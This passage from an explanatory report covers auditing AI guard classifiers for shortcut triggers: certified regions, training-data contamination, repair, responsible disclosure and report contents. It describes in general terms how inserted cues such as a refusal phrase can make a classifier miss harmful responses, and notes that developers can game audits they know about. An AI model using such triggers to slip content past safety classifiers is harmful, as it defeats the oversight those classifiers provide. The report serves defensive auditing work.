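| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |

For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. Coverage evidently differs from the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches. BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same number of harmful texts, but their coverage differs by 35 points, and Llama caught all of them although its coverage was 80%. A classifier with high coverage can also be unusable, since one that labels everything unsafe would reach 100%.

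The region can differ from the class of harmful texts. It may include points that correspond to no text, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a point back into a text to check. It may also leave out harmful texts. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful texts that were not used to draw it. No certificate covers kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 texts.

The most important gap for an audit of shortcuts is that the proof starts after the network has turned the text into numbers. Inserting a refusal could move a harmful response out of the certified region to a point where the score is low. The classifier would then miss the response even though the certificate remained correct. Verifying the network as well would close this gap, but existing methods give bounds too loose to be useful on large transformers.

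### Inputs the classifier may have seen in training

If the test inputs were in the training data, a classifier may have memorised their labels. A cue might then change fewer of its predictions than it would on new inputs, and the audit would understate the weakness. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know an auditor's tests can change a model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

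Contamination is hard to prove from accuracy alone. Young found that all the guard models did worse on his 145 new prompts than on the public ones, but from his counts, about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 labels 97% of harmless prompts correctly and only 22% of harmful ones, so the different mixture alone would lower its accuracy by about 24 points, close to the observed drop of 26. For Qwen3Guard, the mixture accounts for about 3 of the 57 points, so most of its drop needs another explanation. That could be contamination, but the new prompts also disguise harmful requests as professional ones, which may be harder to detect. Young accepts that his results can't settle whether contamination is the cause.

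A better test would be to reword the public prompts while keeping their topic and framing. If accuracy falls on the reworded prompts, it becomes more likely that the classifier memorised the originals or relies on their exact wording. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by writing some of the inputs herself and keeping them private.

### Repair and the repeat audit

Adding correctly labeled texts with the cue to the training data may fix the shortcut for one phrase but not for similar phrases. It can also create the opposite shortcut. For example, if a developer adds thousands of harmful responses that open with a particular refusal, but no harmless ones that do, the classifier may learn to flag genuine refusals with the same wording.

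The synonym set in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* suggests a test for the first problem. The developer can use five of the 15 phrases for the repair and give the auditor the other ten, which nobody may use for training. The auditor should also run a new search on the repaired classifier, since the old trigger was the best one for the classifier before the repair.

Tests of ordinary performance are just as necessary, because making a classifier rely less on a shortcut doesn't make it better at recognising harm. Sadhu and colleagues tried to build a version of their detector that had to use the rule. This version lost most of the original's accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.605, worse than randomly chosen directions in 19 of 20 subject areas, and deleting the rule still made no difference.

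A repaired classifier can show fewer flips simply because it raises more false alarms, as may have happened with the masked Llama Guard models. An audit should therefore compare the classifier before and after the repair at thresholds that give the same false alarm rate on harmless texts. Some of these texts should contain the cue for good reason, such as real refusals or questions about security.

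### What to publish and what to disclose privately

Publishing a working trigger makes the result easier to check but also helps attackers. Young described his most effective attacks in general terms, withheld the templates, and before publication notified the organisations that used the affected models. Kezins and colleagues recommend treating results for individual models as sensitive, even though their counterexamples can't be turned into text.

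How much secrecy helps depends on the trigger. Nobody is likely to guess a string of unrelated tokens from a description, so withholding the string gives the developer time to repair the classifier. Withholding a natural phrase helps less, because a description such as "a polite refusal" is nearly enough to reconstruct it. If the classifier's weights are public, a private warning can't reach everyone who has downloaded a copy, and attackers can search for triggers themselves.

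I would publish the kind of cue, the method as demonstrated on a toy or research classifier, the flip rates with their controls, and any counts from the training data. The auditor should give the developer the exact strings and search settings that work on a deployed classifier, and the two should agree on a date for publishing the rest. An independent group can also receive the strings and settings and confirm the flip rates, so readers don't have to rely on the auditor's word.

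### What an audit report should state

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit judges evidence against a specified claim, a scope and criteria for whether the evidence supports the claim. Casper and colleagues add that readers can't interpret a result without knowing the auditor's access and methods. For an audit of shared shortcuts, the report should therefore state:

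- the claim under test, and the flip rate that would count as a failure, fixed before the test;
- the classifier's version, threshold, prompt template and input slot, the version of any model whose embeddings it reads, and how the auditor counted unreadable answers;
- the auditor's access, the search methods, and the number of candidates and queries, including searches that found nothing;
- where the inputs came from, whether they were public, and which ones played no part in the search;
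- the written policy, who relabelled the changed texts, and how many kept their correct label;
- for each cue or trigger, its position and the number of flips in each direction, with the denominator, a confidence interval and the same figures for the controls;
- which planted shortcuts the same audit found and which it missed;
- any evidence of how often the cue occurs in real traffic, or a statement that there is none;
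- what the developer repaired, the results with new cues, and the change in both kinds of error on ordinary texts;
- what the auditor has withheld and who has received it;
- which changes to the system would require a new audit.
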